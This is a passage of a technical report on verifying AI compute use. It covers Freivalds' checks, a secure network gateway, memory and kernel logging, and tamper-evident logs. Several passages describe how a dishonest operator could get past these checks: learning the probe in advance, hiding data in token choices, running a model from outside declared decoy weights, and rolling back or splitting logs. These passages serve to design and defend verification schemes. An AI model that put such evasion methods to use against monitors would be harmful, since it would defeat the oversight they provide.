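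However, Freivalds' test needs all three matrices, which a small processor outside the accelerator would be slow to fetch. At two bytes per number, they total 1.6 GB and take 25 milliseconds to cross the example chip's host link, while the chip itself could compute the product in about 4 milliseconds at its full listed speed. Recomputing one tile needs only 8 MB of input. A guarantee processor on a slow link would therefore do better to check tiles, while one with direct access to HBM could apply Freivalds' test to randomly chosen products.

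Accelerators round numbers to a few digits, so A(Bx) and Cx differ slightly even when the chip computes correctly. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, measured this difference on NVIDIA GPUs to make hardware benchmarks checkable. They divided the largest difference between the two columns by the largest number in Cx. For correct products, the result was about 0.02 percent in FP16, a two-byte number format, and 0.15 to 0.18 percent in BF16, a two-byte format with fewer digits that is common in training. This relative difference hardly changed with matrix size and rose by at most 26 percent on the other two GPUs compared.

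Alpay and Başaran set the tolerance at three times the largest difference they had measured for a correct product, which came to 0.06 percent for FP16. When they flipped a single bit in a correct FP16 product, the difference rose to 0.2 percent and the test rejected it. Under the same rule, the tolerance for BF16 would be about 0.5 percent, so a 0.2 percent error would pass. A Prover could therefore hide larger errors by declaring a less precise format, so the Verifier also has to confirm the format.

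The Prover must not know the probe before it commits to the result. If it knew that the probe in the small example would be (1, 0), it could write anything in the second column of C and still pass. Alpay and Başaran demonstrated this on a real GPU, where an adversary who knew the probe could corrupt a product by half its total magnitude without failing the check. A coordinated version of the attack passed the checks on four identical devices at once.

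They solve this by deriving the probe from a hash of the claimed result, so any change to the result also changes the probe. Nobody has to send a challenge, but a dishonest Prover can privately try false results until one passes. In the worst case, this would take only about 256 attempts with eight probes, and about a trillion with forty. If the Verifier draws the probe after receiving the hash of the result, the Prover gets only one attempt.

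Freivalds' test applies only to matrix products. Attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others, consists of two such products with a softmax between them. Alpay and Başaran check the softmax separately, using the fact that its outputs for each token must add up to one. Repeating an operation and comparing the results doesn't catch a fault that produces the same wrong answer every time.

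Passing every test shows only that the chip multiplied A by B correctly, which it would also do when running a forbidden model. The Verifier also needs to know that A contains the declared weights and B the declared data, so the Prover must commit to the inputs as well as the results and link each operation to the ones before it.

### A gateway at the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues focus on the point with the least traffic. Their Secure Gateway Device would cover every line between the data centre and the outside world, and would sit just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on the internet. A secret job could still run inside the data centre, but its results would have to pass through the gateway before anyone outside could use them. This assumes that guards and sensors stop the Prover from carrying out a disk or sending the results by radio.

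A sender can hide a message in many parts of ordinary traffic. For example, the sender can choose an internet connection's port number almost freely. A client that picks 5000 for "no" and 5001 for "yes" can send one bit per connection, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections a second. The gateway therefore overwrites such fields with random numbers, which the two sides generate by a coin flip so that neither can hide a message in them. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since their timing could carry a message too.

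A processor that the Verifier trusts then hashes the contents of the packets. The Prover doesn't trust this processor, which handles the Prover's secrets and is connected to the outside. The design addresses this distrust with passive splitters. In the simplest type, the glass cores of two fibres are fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. The splitter has no electronics to sabotage, and Cankaya expects both sides to be able to inspect it with a microscope.

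One splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier's hash processor sends. The Prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the hashes match. The hashes then pass through a device that the Prover controls, which sends them on at regular times so that the Verifier's processor can't signal through its timing. The Verifier doesn't trust that device, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the Verifier's processor, which confirms that the hashes haven't changed. Each side needs to trust only its own electronics and the glass. *If you can't trust, then verify* proposes the name "Glass Perimeter" for such an arrangement and describes it as in early development, with mostly engineering tasks left.

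The storage estimate assumes 100,000 GPUs of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. If every token travels in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of formatting, the cluster sends out 40 GB/s. A year of this traffic would produce 6.3 × 10¹⁵ hashes, which would take up 200 PB of the Verifier's storage, and the Prover would have to keep 1,260 PB of original data. The €22.5 million for drives mentioned earlier is based on this total. Cankaya and colleagues call the estimate a pessimistic upper bound. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would reduce the Verifier's share to 2 PB.

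Hashing packets in groups makes more work for the Prover. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the cluster answers one request with 120 tokens and the next with 70. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge about that hash, the Prover has to find both requests and reproduce both answers. Very large groups would be impractical, since a challenge to a hash covering a whole month would mean repeating a month of computation.

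Very small groups would expose users' conversations. If each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the Verifier could guess the token as easily as the letters in the earlier hashing example, since a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner's could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

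In theory, the hashing is easy. Twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit would handle about 51 GB/s, more than the cluster's entire estimated output, and would occupy 13 percent of a programmable chip that costs about $4,000. Stock exchanges already use network taps built from such chips to record trades, and other researchers have built devices that clean up packet headers at 12.5 GB/s.

Nobody has yet combined these parts into a gateway. The closest thing to a test was a Python simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than staff. It could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one verification server. Security specialists would then have to attack it, because the main claim made for the design is that a state can't get information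 past it.

### What passes through an honest-looking gateway

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. When the Verifier repeats a computation on different hardware, rounding may occasionally produce a different token, so the check has to accept small deviations. A Prover can hide a message in its choices among the acceptable tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

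Checking more samples doesn't help, because every one of these answers passes, so the tolerance has to shrink. Cankaya and colleagues point out that inference can already be repeated exactly if the hardware, the software and the number of requests handled together stay the same, so they would require the Prover to log those conditions. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead proposes measuring the leak. The Verifier challenges the Prover to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. A better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message.

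False records are another way out, and here the sampling formula applies. The table gives the probability of finding at least one.

| Share of records that are false | 3,200 checks | 1,000,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0003% | 0.1% |

Even a million checks would almost certainly miss a falsification of one record in a billion. In a year's traffic of 1,260 PB, that fraction amounts to 1.26 GB, enough for a small model with about 600 million weights or the written results of a great many secret experiments. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model within the same traffic would require falsifying about eight records in every ten million. The Verifier would need four million checks a year, or 11,000 a day, to have a 96 percent chance of finding one of them.

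The share of traffic that is false can also be much smaller than the share of computing that is undeclared. If the Prover secretly used 10,000 of the 100,000 chips for training and sent out one model at the end, a tenth of the computing would be undeclared but less than a millionth of the traffic would be false. A Verifier that could check what a random chip was doing at a random time would need only about 30 checks to find the hidden job with 96 percent probability. This is a strong reason to combine the gateway with records from the chips, such as memory snapshots or the attestations of guarantee processors.

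### Whether catching one instance is enough

Supporters of random sampling argue that it doesn't need to catch every violation, because one proven case is enough to defeat a covert adversary's purpose. Cankaya, following the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, states that cheating isn't worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. At a detection probability of 96 percent, the loss need only be slightly larger than the gain, but at 0.1 percent it must be more than a thousand times the gain, which few treaties could credibly threaten.

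Some of the checks in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* would rely on inspector agents, AI programs that judge whether a model was used for a forbidden purpose. In the comments, a reader named Fowler expected these agents to raise many false alarms, which a cheating Prover could use to persuade the Verifier to ignore the real ones. Another commenter added that the Prover wouldn't have to avoid the samples. It could keep its violations about as frequent as the false alarms and wait for the Verifier to get used to the alarms.

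A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm, and the Verifier makes 3,200 checks. An honest Prover will cause 3.2 alarms on average, and one that falsifies 0.1 percent of its records will cause 6.4. To accuse an honest Prover less than 1 percent of the time, the Verifier must see at least nine alarms before making an accusation. It will then catch the dishonest Prover in only 20 percent of audits instead of 96 percent.

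Cankaya's paper addresses part of this problem. A check can fail because of cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a mistake in the checking software, and the failure alone doesn't show which. The paper therefore calls for tests that identify the usual false alarms before the system goes into use. The two sides would also agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. In this scheme, the Prover fails outright if it can't produce the original data or if the data doesn't match its hash. If the repeated computation gives a different output, or the two sides' computers give different results, the failure leads only to an investigation.

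The second commenter also doubted that the Prover could make its computations exactly repeatable across a whole data centre. Cankaya replied that this is already normal for inference under fixed conditions and easy to test. The commenter accepted the point for inference but not for training, and complained that Cankaya still hadn't answered Fowler about false alarms.

How strongly a failed check indicates a violation probably depends on the kind of check. When a hash doesn't match, the Verifier can run the check again. A random fault in the checking computer is unlikely to recur, but a false record will fail every time. The Prover can prevent most innocent failures on its own side by keeping several copies of its data, so one repeated mismatch is strong evidence of a violation. However, an inspector agent that misjudges an innocent conversation will probably misjudge it again, so the Verifier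 learns very little by repeating the check. An agreement could count only the exact checks as proof of a violation and use the inspector agents to decide which records to examine next.

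## Logging selected memory regions and instructions

Many rules concern only which model a chip held or which operations it performed. A region log is enough to check compliance with these rules, and it takes less time and storage than a full snapshot. The Prover also doesn't have to keep copies of the key-value cache, which contains traces of users' conversations.

A realistic size for one shard of a large model is 20 GB. *BOOST* (2026), a proposal for reading HBM and host memory at the same time, gives the size of DeepSeek R1's weights as 670 GB, which would be about 21 GB per chip if split evenly over 32 chips. The table applies the earlier estimates to a 20 GB region, assuming one job on all 100,000 chips of the example cluster and 10,000 snapshots a day.

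| | Weight region, 20 GB | Whole memory, 192 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read | 2.5 milliseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Time to hash, at the estimated speed | 21 milliseconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Time to copy to the host | 0.3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Daily delay if the chip only hashes while frozen | 3.5 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Daily delay if it also copies while frozen | 52 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
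| Copies to store each day | 0.2 PB | 1.9 PB |

Even with copying, the job would lose 3.6 percent of the day, less than the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne think developers might tolerate under a regulation. But the recorder has to know which addresses hold the weights, which is the hardest part of the design.

### What each region reveals

The sizes below are for a chip responsible for ten billion weights at two bytes each.

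| Logged item | What it reveals | How often it changes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which model the chip holds | Every step in training, never while serving one model | 20 GB |
| Optimizer state | That the chip is training, and how recent steps went | Every training step | 120 GB |
| Input batch | What the model is learning from or answering | Every step or request | Usually megabytes |
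| Outputs | Answers, results for other chips, or a finished model | Every step or token | From bytes to gigabytes |
| Kernels | The operations and the sizes of the matrices | Up to thousands of launches a second | About 1 KB per launch |

A chip that only answers users doesn't need optimizer state, so finding two running averages for every weight is strong evidence of training. The Verifier would also need the optimizer state to work out what the next training step should produce, but this state is six times as large as the weights. When Jin and colleagues switched Llama-3.1-8B from a simple optimizer to AdamW, the data their system stored for 2,048 training examples grew from 146 to 207 GB.

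Input batches are small, but training programs usually shuffle the data, which would change an ordinary hash of the whole dataset. Gan and Ghodsi avoid this problem by hashing each example when it reaches the GPU and adding the hash to a running sum for its data provider. The order of the examples doesn't affect the sum, so after one pass through the data it should match the total the provider signed. A match confirms that the declared data arrived, but it doesn't rule out other data. Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover could encode the real training data in harmless-looking inputs or generate it inside the cluster.

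Outputs have the same weakness, since a Prover could hide a forbidden model's weights in an ordinary-looking result. Logging outputs is still useful for checking declared work. When Jin and colleagues hashed activations during inference, their two language models became 4 to 15 percent slower, and each request used about 1 to 4 MB of storage.

### Finding the weights in memory

Nothing in HBM marks which addresses hold which data. When a program needs space, an allocator, usually part of the training framework, chooses the addresses. Gan and Ghodsi explain that PyTorch keeps a table linking each layer's name to its weights. This table is part of the Prover's software, so the Verifier can't assume it is accurate. The chip also translates the program's addresses into physical ones. A recorder under the HBM would receive only the physical addresses, so it would also need a reliable copy of the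 translation.

The Prover could declare the regions in advance. In Baker and colleagues' workload certificates, it attaches a declaration to each AI job, stating whether the job is training or inference and where the weights, training data and users' data will be. The system software then compares the declaration with the code and with what happens in memory. In a training job, for example, chips should regularly combine their results to update the weights, and the weights should be the main thing that leaves the cluster at the end. The Verifier could also run its own secret tests in a TEE, which would return only a few bits to avoid leaking the model. Baker and colleagues list checking the declarations as an open problem when the Prover is deliberately obscuring its work.

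The Prover could make a false declaration by loading an approved model into the declared region as a decoy, leaving it unused, and running a forbidden model from elsewhere. Inference normally rereads the weights for each new token, so a chiplet under the HBM might detect that the chip was hardly reading the declared region. The Prover could respond by having the chip read the decoy too. That would slow down a chip whose memory was already busy, but many chips have spare bandwidth. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, found that an H100 serving a small model to one user achieved only 27 percent of its peak memory bandwidth. A rarely read region also isn't necessarily a decoy, because some models, including DeepSeek R1, use only part of their weights for each token.

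An honest declaration can go out of date. Suppose blocks 1 to 4 of a ten-block memory hold the weights. The job then crashes and restarts, and the allocator puts the weights in blocks 5 to 8. A recorder with the old map will hash whatever is now in blocks 1 to 4, and the honest Prover will fail the audit. A dishonest Prover could leave the approved model in the old blocks and run a different model from the new ones.

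To prevent this, the recorder could require a new declaration before a program reuses a declared block, and include a hash of the current map in every log entry. Weights and optimizer state usually keep their addresses for a whole run, so new declarations needn't be frequent. However, some training methods assemble a full copy of each layer just before using it and then discard it, so copies of the weights may briefly appear at other addresses.

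Shavit suggests that the Verifier could instead work out the regions later. The recorder logs the regions that supposedly hold the weights and the compiled code on the chip. At the audit, the Prover supplies the source code. The Verifier checks that the source code matches the compiled code and analyses how it allocates memory. Shavit adds that developers could modify standard tools such as PyTorch to make this analysis easier.

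If the Prover lied about the regions, the Verifier may discover this but will have no hash of the real weights. Memory that moves during the run is also a problem, because kernels usually receive memory addresses only when the host launches them. The log would have to include those addresses, or the Verifier would have to reconstruct every allocation up to the snapshot. The Prover may also refuse to reveal its source code, in which case the analysis would have to take place somewhere that keeps the code secret. Baker and colleagues call matching kernels to declared code an unsolved problem and consider two approaches, in which the Verifier either predicts the kernels from the code or reconstructs the code from the kernels.

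A Merkle tree over the whole memory would reduce the harm from wrongly guessing where the weights are. Computing the tree would take the full 0.2 seconds, but the Prover would need to save only the weights and the hashes of the other blocks. If the analysis later showed that the weights had been in different blocks, the Prover would have to produce those blocks or fail the audit.

Shavit's more invasive option is to run only approved code. A server that the Verifier trusts checks that a program keeps its weights in a fixed region and then signs the program, and the chip's firmware blocks any unsigned code. Apple controls iPhone apps in a similar way. Petrie and Aarne describe a related scheme in which developers can use the chip only through a framework that has limited functions and handles all memory allocation. The framework could notify the recorder whenever it moved the weights, or never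 move them.

Approved code can still be misused if it is too general. A matrix multiplication kernel processes weights and activations the same way, so a Prover might send a second model through the region meant for inputs. Petrie and Aarne also warn that adapting PyTorch could leave security holes, since its developers didn't design it to resist this kind of attack. If such a hole let a program move the weights without notifying the recorder, the fixed layout would no longer reliably show where the weights are.

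Approval would also slow down researchers, who change their code constantly. Some programs compile new kernels while running, as Gan and Ghodsi's hashing tool does. Signed code therefore seems most practical for inference, where the same program may run for weeks.

### Comparing a served model with an approved one

Inference is the easier case because the weights don't change. After testing a model, an evaluator records its hash. The recorder later hashes the weight region of a chip that is supposed to be serving that model. If the hashes match, the chip held the tested model, and the Verifier doesn't need to see the weights or ask for a preimage. Jin and colleagues rely on a similar commitment, in which a cloud company publishes its base model's hash before agreeing to any contract so that it can't prepare a sabotaged version for a particular customer.

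The chip could compute the hash while the model loads. Spoczynski and Melara describe a tree that grows as each chunk of the model arrives. Loading 140 GB over the example chip's host link takes 2.2 seconds, while hashing it should take about 0.15 seconds, so the chip could easily keep up. But several ordinary changes an operator can make to a model will change its hash.

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits, which completely changes their hash. Operators have good reason to use it because it saves memory and can speed up inference. At four bits each, 70 billion weights take up 35 GB, compared with 140 GB at 16 bits. On an L4, a smaller NVIDIA GPU, Chen measured 62 milliseconds per token for the seven-billion-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B in BF16, and 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds with three methods that use about four bits per weight. Each method stores the model as different bytes, so each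 produces a different hash.

The Verifier could keep an approved hash for every format, or approve the conversion program and run it on the approved weights to compute the expected hash. Some conversion methods use sample data to decide how to round, so the Prover would have to keep that data too. Quantization can also change a model's behaviour, so the evaluator may need to repeat the safety tests.

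Sharding changes what each chip holds. Take a model with four weights, a and b in the top row of a matrix and c and d in the bottom row. An operator with two chips could split the matrix by row, so that the chips hold ab and cd, or by column, so that they hold ac and bd. The hash of abcd doesn't match the hash of any of these shards. If the evaluator records a separate hash for each weight, the Verifier can check either arrangement.

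The same approach works for real models, with larger pieces. Gan and Ghodsi's tool can produce a hash for each layer, which is enough when every chip holds whole layers. When operators split layers between chips, the pieces have to be smaller than a layer. A list with one hash for each megabyte of DeepSeek R1 would take up only 21 MB, but operators would have to split the model at the boundaries between those pieces.

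Adapters are harder to deal with because they can change a model's answers without changing its original weights. In LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a few small matrices whose results the chip adds to those of the original layers. Jin and colleagues tested LoRA on two of the matrices in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. With their settings, each layer's adapter has

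64 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 64 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 851,968 weights.

The whole adapter has 27 million weights and takes up 55 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model. If the operator keeps the adapter separate, the region holding the original weights will still match the approved hash, so the adapter needs its own declared region and approval. This arrangement suits a company that offers many versions of one model because, as Spoczynski and Melara point out, a Verifier can check the shared part once and reuse the result.

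The operator can also merge the adapter into the weights, which changes the hashes of the affected matrices. The Verifier would then have to repeat the merge using the approved model and the declared adapter. In either case, a region log can't rule out an undeclared 55 MB adapter elsewhere in memory.

A chiplet under the HBM could make repeated hashing of the weights unnecessary. It would hash them once, after the operator loaded them, and then monitor their memory region for writes. If there were none, the first hash would still be valid a month later.

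### Tying a training hash to its step

Training changes the weights at every step, so the Verifier has no approved hash to compare them with. The Verifier has to compare each hash with what the declared training should have produced by that step. A log entry therefore needs the step number as well as the time, the chip's serial number, the memory map and the hash.

The Prover's program supplies the step number and could falsify it. If the recorder also logs kernels, it can count the optimizer updates itself. The clock provides a rougher check. A run with five-second steps completes 17,280 steps a day. If one chip logs step 100,000 at noon on Monday and another logs step 112,960 at noon on Tuesday, 4,320 steps, or six hours of work, are missing. The Prover would have to explain what the cluster was doing during that time.

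Jin and colleagues hash the weights and optimizer state at fixed steps. The end of one interval is also the start of the next, so the hashes form a chain back to the original model. For Qwen3-14B, lengthening the interval from 8 to 16 steps reduced the overhead from 17 to 11 percent and the stored data from 206 to 179 GB. Storage fell only modestly because the system still had to record activations and gradients at every step.

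The example cluster could hash its weights after every step with little overhead. If each step takes five seconds, 21 milliseconds of hashing adds 0.4 percent. Including the optimizer state raises the amount of data to 140 GB and the overhead to 2.9 percent. All the chips would pause together, so none would have to wait for the others. As with full snapshots, the Prover would save only occasional copies and recompute the rest.

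The Verifier would also need random snapshots, because a Prover that had already completed the declared run could load the saved weights just before each scheduled hash. The Verifier would use the scheduled hashes to follow the declared run's progress and the random snapshots to test whether the chips were working on it.

### Logging the kernels

A kernel log records the operations a chip ran rather than the contents of its memory. Each entry identifies a kernel, the sizes of its matrices and the memory addresses it used. The sequence of entries can distinguish training from inference, because only training needs kernels that compute gradients and update the weights. But it doesn't identify the model, because two models with the same structure and different weights can produce identical logs.

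Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator may process 10 kernels a second, each described in 1 KB. For 100,000 chips, this comes to 1 GB/s, or 86 TB a day. Measurements of inference show that their estimate is far too low. Chen divides each of Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 layers into ten kernels, so each new token takes about 280 launches. On an H100 with one user, a token took 14.83 milliseconds, which means nearly 19,000 launches a second.

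| Workload | Launches per chip per second | Log for 100,000 chips, at 1 KB per launch |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's estimate | 10 | 1 GB/s |
| Only very large matrix products, 4 milliseconds each | 250 | 25 GB/s |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, four long conversations at once | 4,900 | 490 GB/s |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one short conversation | 18,900 | 1.9 TB/s |

The second row is a rough guide to training, which generally uses larger matrices than inference. It assumes the chip only multiplies matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. Real training also runs many smaller kernels, so 250 launches a second is probably too low.

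Compression can remove most of this data because the same kernels run repeatedly. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) reports that, while models were generating tokens, NVIDIA's matrix library always used the same kernel for a given type of multiplication. Attention used two kernels. The recorder could store each kernel's description once and then refer to it by a short number.

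CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature, allows even more compression because the host records a sequence of kernels once and then starts the whole sequence with a single command. In Chen's test, this reduced the time per token to 11.78 milliseconds, so the host would issue 85 commands a second instead of launching thousands of kernels. If each log entry held a 32-byte hash of the sequence and an 8-byte timestamp, the cluster would produce 340 MB/s. That is a third of Petrie and Aarne's estimate and would fill about one 28 TB hard drive a day. A recorded sequence also reuses the same memory addresses each time, which would help the Verifier find the weights.

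Logging only the busiest kernels would be a mistake. According to *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), the top five kernels accounted for over 90 percent of the time spent processing prompts and over 85 percent of the time spent generating tokens. Across the example cluster, the remaining 15 percent could be as much computing time as 15,000 chips provide.

Changes in programming could make kernel logs less informative. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* argues that stable kernel choices make it easier to write persistent kernels, which stay on the chip and do work that would otherwise need many launches. The log would then show one launch instead of hundreds. If the kernel read its next instructions from memory, the recorder would have to log that memory too.

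The Verifier also needs to know that the chip's instructions do what the manufacturer claims. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning a random sample of the logged kernels on hardware that both sides have secured. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running inside the data centre could search the logs for disguised work. The Verifier could search old logs again whenever it had a better model, so a covert adversary could never be sure that its work would stay hidden.

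### From kernels to a compute graph

A compute graph records operations and the connections between them. Suppose a chip multiplies X by W to get Y, and then adds B to get Z. A list of kernels shows a multiplication and an addition. The graph also shows that the addition used the Y from that multiplication, so Z depends on X, W and B. In a training run, the Verifier could use the graph to find the weights without relying on the Prover's map, because the weights are the arrays that the optimizer updates and the next step reuses.

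The Prover could declare the whole graph before the job starts. The guarantee processor would check the graph against the rules and then confirm that the chip followed it. This works only when the steps are known in advance, as in a simple model that generates a fixed number of tokens. It would fail for a mixture-of-experts model, where the data determines which parts of the model process each token. There are also mathematical limits on what anyone can prove about a program without running it.

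Alternatively, the Prover could declare each operation as the chip performs it. The log then contains only what happened, so the guarantee processor doesn't have to consider every path the program might have taken. Accelerators use relatively few kinds of operation, and Petrie and Aarne suggest building a library of standard ones that the guarantee processor knows how to check. They think automated checks on such a log would be the most significant breakthrough that research on these methods could bring, but expect it to take a lot of work.

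No single guarantee processor could hold the whole graph for a large cluster. Even at Petrie and Aarne's low estimate, a million chips would add 10 GB to the graph every second, more than a solid-state drive can write. The processors would have to share the analysis or keep only what a particular rule requires.

For a limit on training compute, a short list of operation counts, one per chip, is enough. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and sends its whole list with any data that leaves the chip. The receiver adds new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for chips already listed. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's list then shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. If the chips kept only a single running total, A would add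 B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice.

Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so the list for 100,000 chips takes less than 3 MB. The list must also include hashes of any data from outside the cluster. Otherwise the Prover could bring in a half-trained model as ordinary data and start counting again from zero. An auditor would later have to confirm where the outside data came from.

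### Updating a hash as the memory changes

A recorder that sees every write could update a region's hash continuously instead of freezing the chip and reading the region again. With a Merkle tree, changing one block changes only the hashes from that block up to the root. If c changes to x in the four-letter example, the recorder computes new hashes for x, the pair x and d, and the root, and can reuse the hash of the first pair. For 192 GB in one-megabyte blocks, each change affects 18 hashes above the block.

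Gan and Ghodsi also use lattice hashing, which replaces the tree with a sum of the block hashes. Each block's hash includes its position, so swapping two blocks changes the total. Suppose four blocks have the hashes 7, 2, 9 and 4, and the recorder keeps only the remainder after dividing their sum by 16. The sum is 22, so the recorder keeps 6. If the third hash changes from 9 to 12, the recorder subtracts 9 from 6 and adds 12 to get 9, without reading the other blocks. Real totals are much longer, but Gan and Ghodsi's 64 bytes may still be too short for an audit, because a Prover that can choose the contents of many blocks could search for a different combination with the same total.

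Secure processors use integrity trees to detect outside tampering with memory. The processor keeps the tree's root on the chip and checks data from memory against it. For a memory record, the current root would serve as an instant snapshot that the chiplet would only need to sign.

Such trees add a lot of overhead when the blocks are small. At 64 bytes per block, 192 GB contains three billion blocks. An eight-byte code for each would take up 24 GB, and a tree that joined eight blocks at a time would need 11 levels. Intel's original SGX, a type of TEE, maintained a tree over only about 128 MB of memory, and Intel dropped the tree when it extended SGX to hundreds of gigabytes on servers.

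Larger blocks suit AI work better because accelerators mostly write long stretches of data. With one-megabyte blocks, the lowest level of hashes takes up only 6 MB, but even a tiny change requires rehashing a whole megabyte. The chiplet also has to keep up with the memory. The hashing circuits considered for the network gateway handle about 4 GB/s each, so a chiplet would need about 235 of them to match the full 1 TB/s of one HBM stack.

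A less demanding design would only track which blocks had changed, using one bit per megabyte, or 24 KB for the whole chip. At the next snapshot, the recorder would hash the marked blocks and reuse the old hashes for the rest. On a chip serving a 140 GB model, this would leave at most 52 GB to hash and shorten the freeze from 0.2 seconds to about 0.05. In training it would save very little, because nearly every block changes at each step.

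## Storing the log so that changes and deletions show

An audit may come months after the recorder has hashed the memory. Until then the log usually sits in the Prover's building, where the Prover can edit it or delete parts of it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider this impractical to prevent. They designed a log in which auditors can detect every change if they check the log.

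### One log entry

Suppose a chip in the example cluster freezes for a snapshot on the afternoon of 3 March 2027. The recorder writes an entry with six fields.

| Field | Size | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 16 bytes | The chip's serial number | Ties the entry to one device |
| Time | 8 bytes | 3 March 2027, 14:05:09 | Places the entry within the declared work |
| Counter | 8 bytes | 12 | Reveals missing entries |
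| Region | 32 bytes | Hash of the memory map | Fixes which addresses the recorder read |
| Memory hash | 32 bytes | Root of the tree over those addresses | Fixes what they held |
| Previous entry's hash | 32 bytes | Hash of entry 11 | Fixes the order and all earlier entries |

The recorder signs these 128 bytes with the chip's protected key, then stores the entry on the chip or sends it to a server. At the audit, the Verifier checks the signature, confirms the link to entry 11 and asks the Prover for the preimage.

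Both sides must turn the fields into exactly the same bytes, because a time written as 14:05 and one written as 2:05 pm have different hashes. Alpay and Başaran therefore fix the order of the fields and the format of every number in their benchmark records. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives every field the same length, because in uses such as clinical trials an unusually long record might reveal that it concerns a medical image. Kao proves that forging an entry, or making one entry fit two different events, would require breaking the hash function or the signature scheme, but the proof doesn't cover a recorder that signs false data.

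### Hash chains and tree logs

Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so the entries form a hash chain. If the Prover changes entry 2, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. Updating the hash in entry 3 breaks its link with entry 4, and so on to the end. The latest hash therefore commits the Prover to the whole history.

Alpay and Başaran built a small record of 240 observations with links of this kind. A program can check the whole record in one pass, without a network connection or the original hardware.

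An auditor has to read every later entry to confirm that an old entry belongs to a chain. This is easy for a single chip, whose snapshots, about 36 a year, take up less than 5 KB. A server that collects entries from all 100,000 chips would receive 3.65 million a year, or 467 MB. Crosby and Wallach replace the chain with a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive.

Take a log that had three entries on Monday and has four on Tuesday. Their hashes are h₁ to h₄, and P stands for H(h₁ ‖ h₂), the combined hash of the first two. The auditor has received a root on each day:

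Monday's root = H( P ‖ H(h₃ ‖ empty) )

Tuesday's root = H( P ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

To prove that entry 3 is in Tuesday's log, the Prover reveals the entry, h₄ and P, as in the earlier four-letter example. Crosby and Wallach call this a membership proof.

An incremental proof shows that Tuesday's log begins with Monday's log unchanged. The Prover sends P, h₃ and h₄. The auditor first computes the root with the fourth place empty, which should give Monday's root, and then with h₄ in that place, which should give Tuesday's. If both match, the auditor knows that the first three entries are the same on both days without having seen them. If the Prover had altered entry 2 overnight, P would have changed too, and no single value of P would fit both roots.

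For the example cluster's yearly log, a membership proof needs 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 80 million entries from ordinary computer logs. It could use 3 KB of data to prove that an entry was present, where a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. One processor core added 1,750 entries a second, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. The example cluster makes only one snapshot every 8.6 seconds. Even if every chip logged a hash after each five-second training step, two such cores could handle the 20,000 entries a second if other hardware did the signing.

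The tree can also carry labels, such as the chip or the type of entry, which let the Prover prove that a search returned every matching entry. An auditor who asks for all of one chip's entries from March can then be sure that none is missing. The Prover could also use the labels in an agreed clean-up, for example by deleting routine entries after two years and proving that it kept every snapshot. Nordberg (2014) writes in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency, the public system for logging websites' security certificates, uses the same kind of tree.

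### Deleted endings and double logs

Signatures and hash links expose a changed entry, but a dishonest Prover has other options.

| Attack | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | Replace the hash in entry 12 with that of a harmless model | The signature on entry 12 and the link in entry 13 |
| Truncation | Delete entries 13 to 15, the latest ones | A counter that can't go down, or a report of the latest entry sent outside |
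| Rollback | Restore a copy of the log from before a forbidden run and continue from there | A failed incremental proof from a root the auditor already holds |
| Split view | Show one log to a national regulator and another to treaty inspectors | A comparison of the roots each auditor received |

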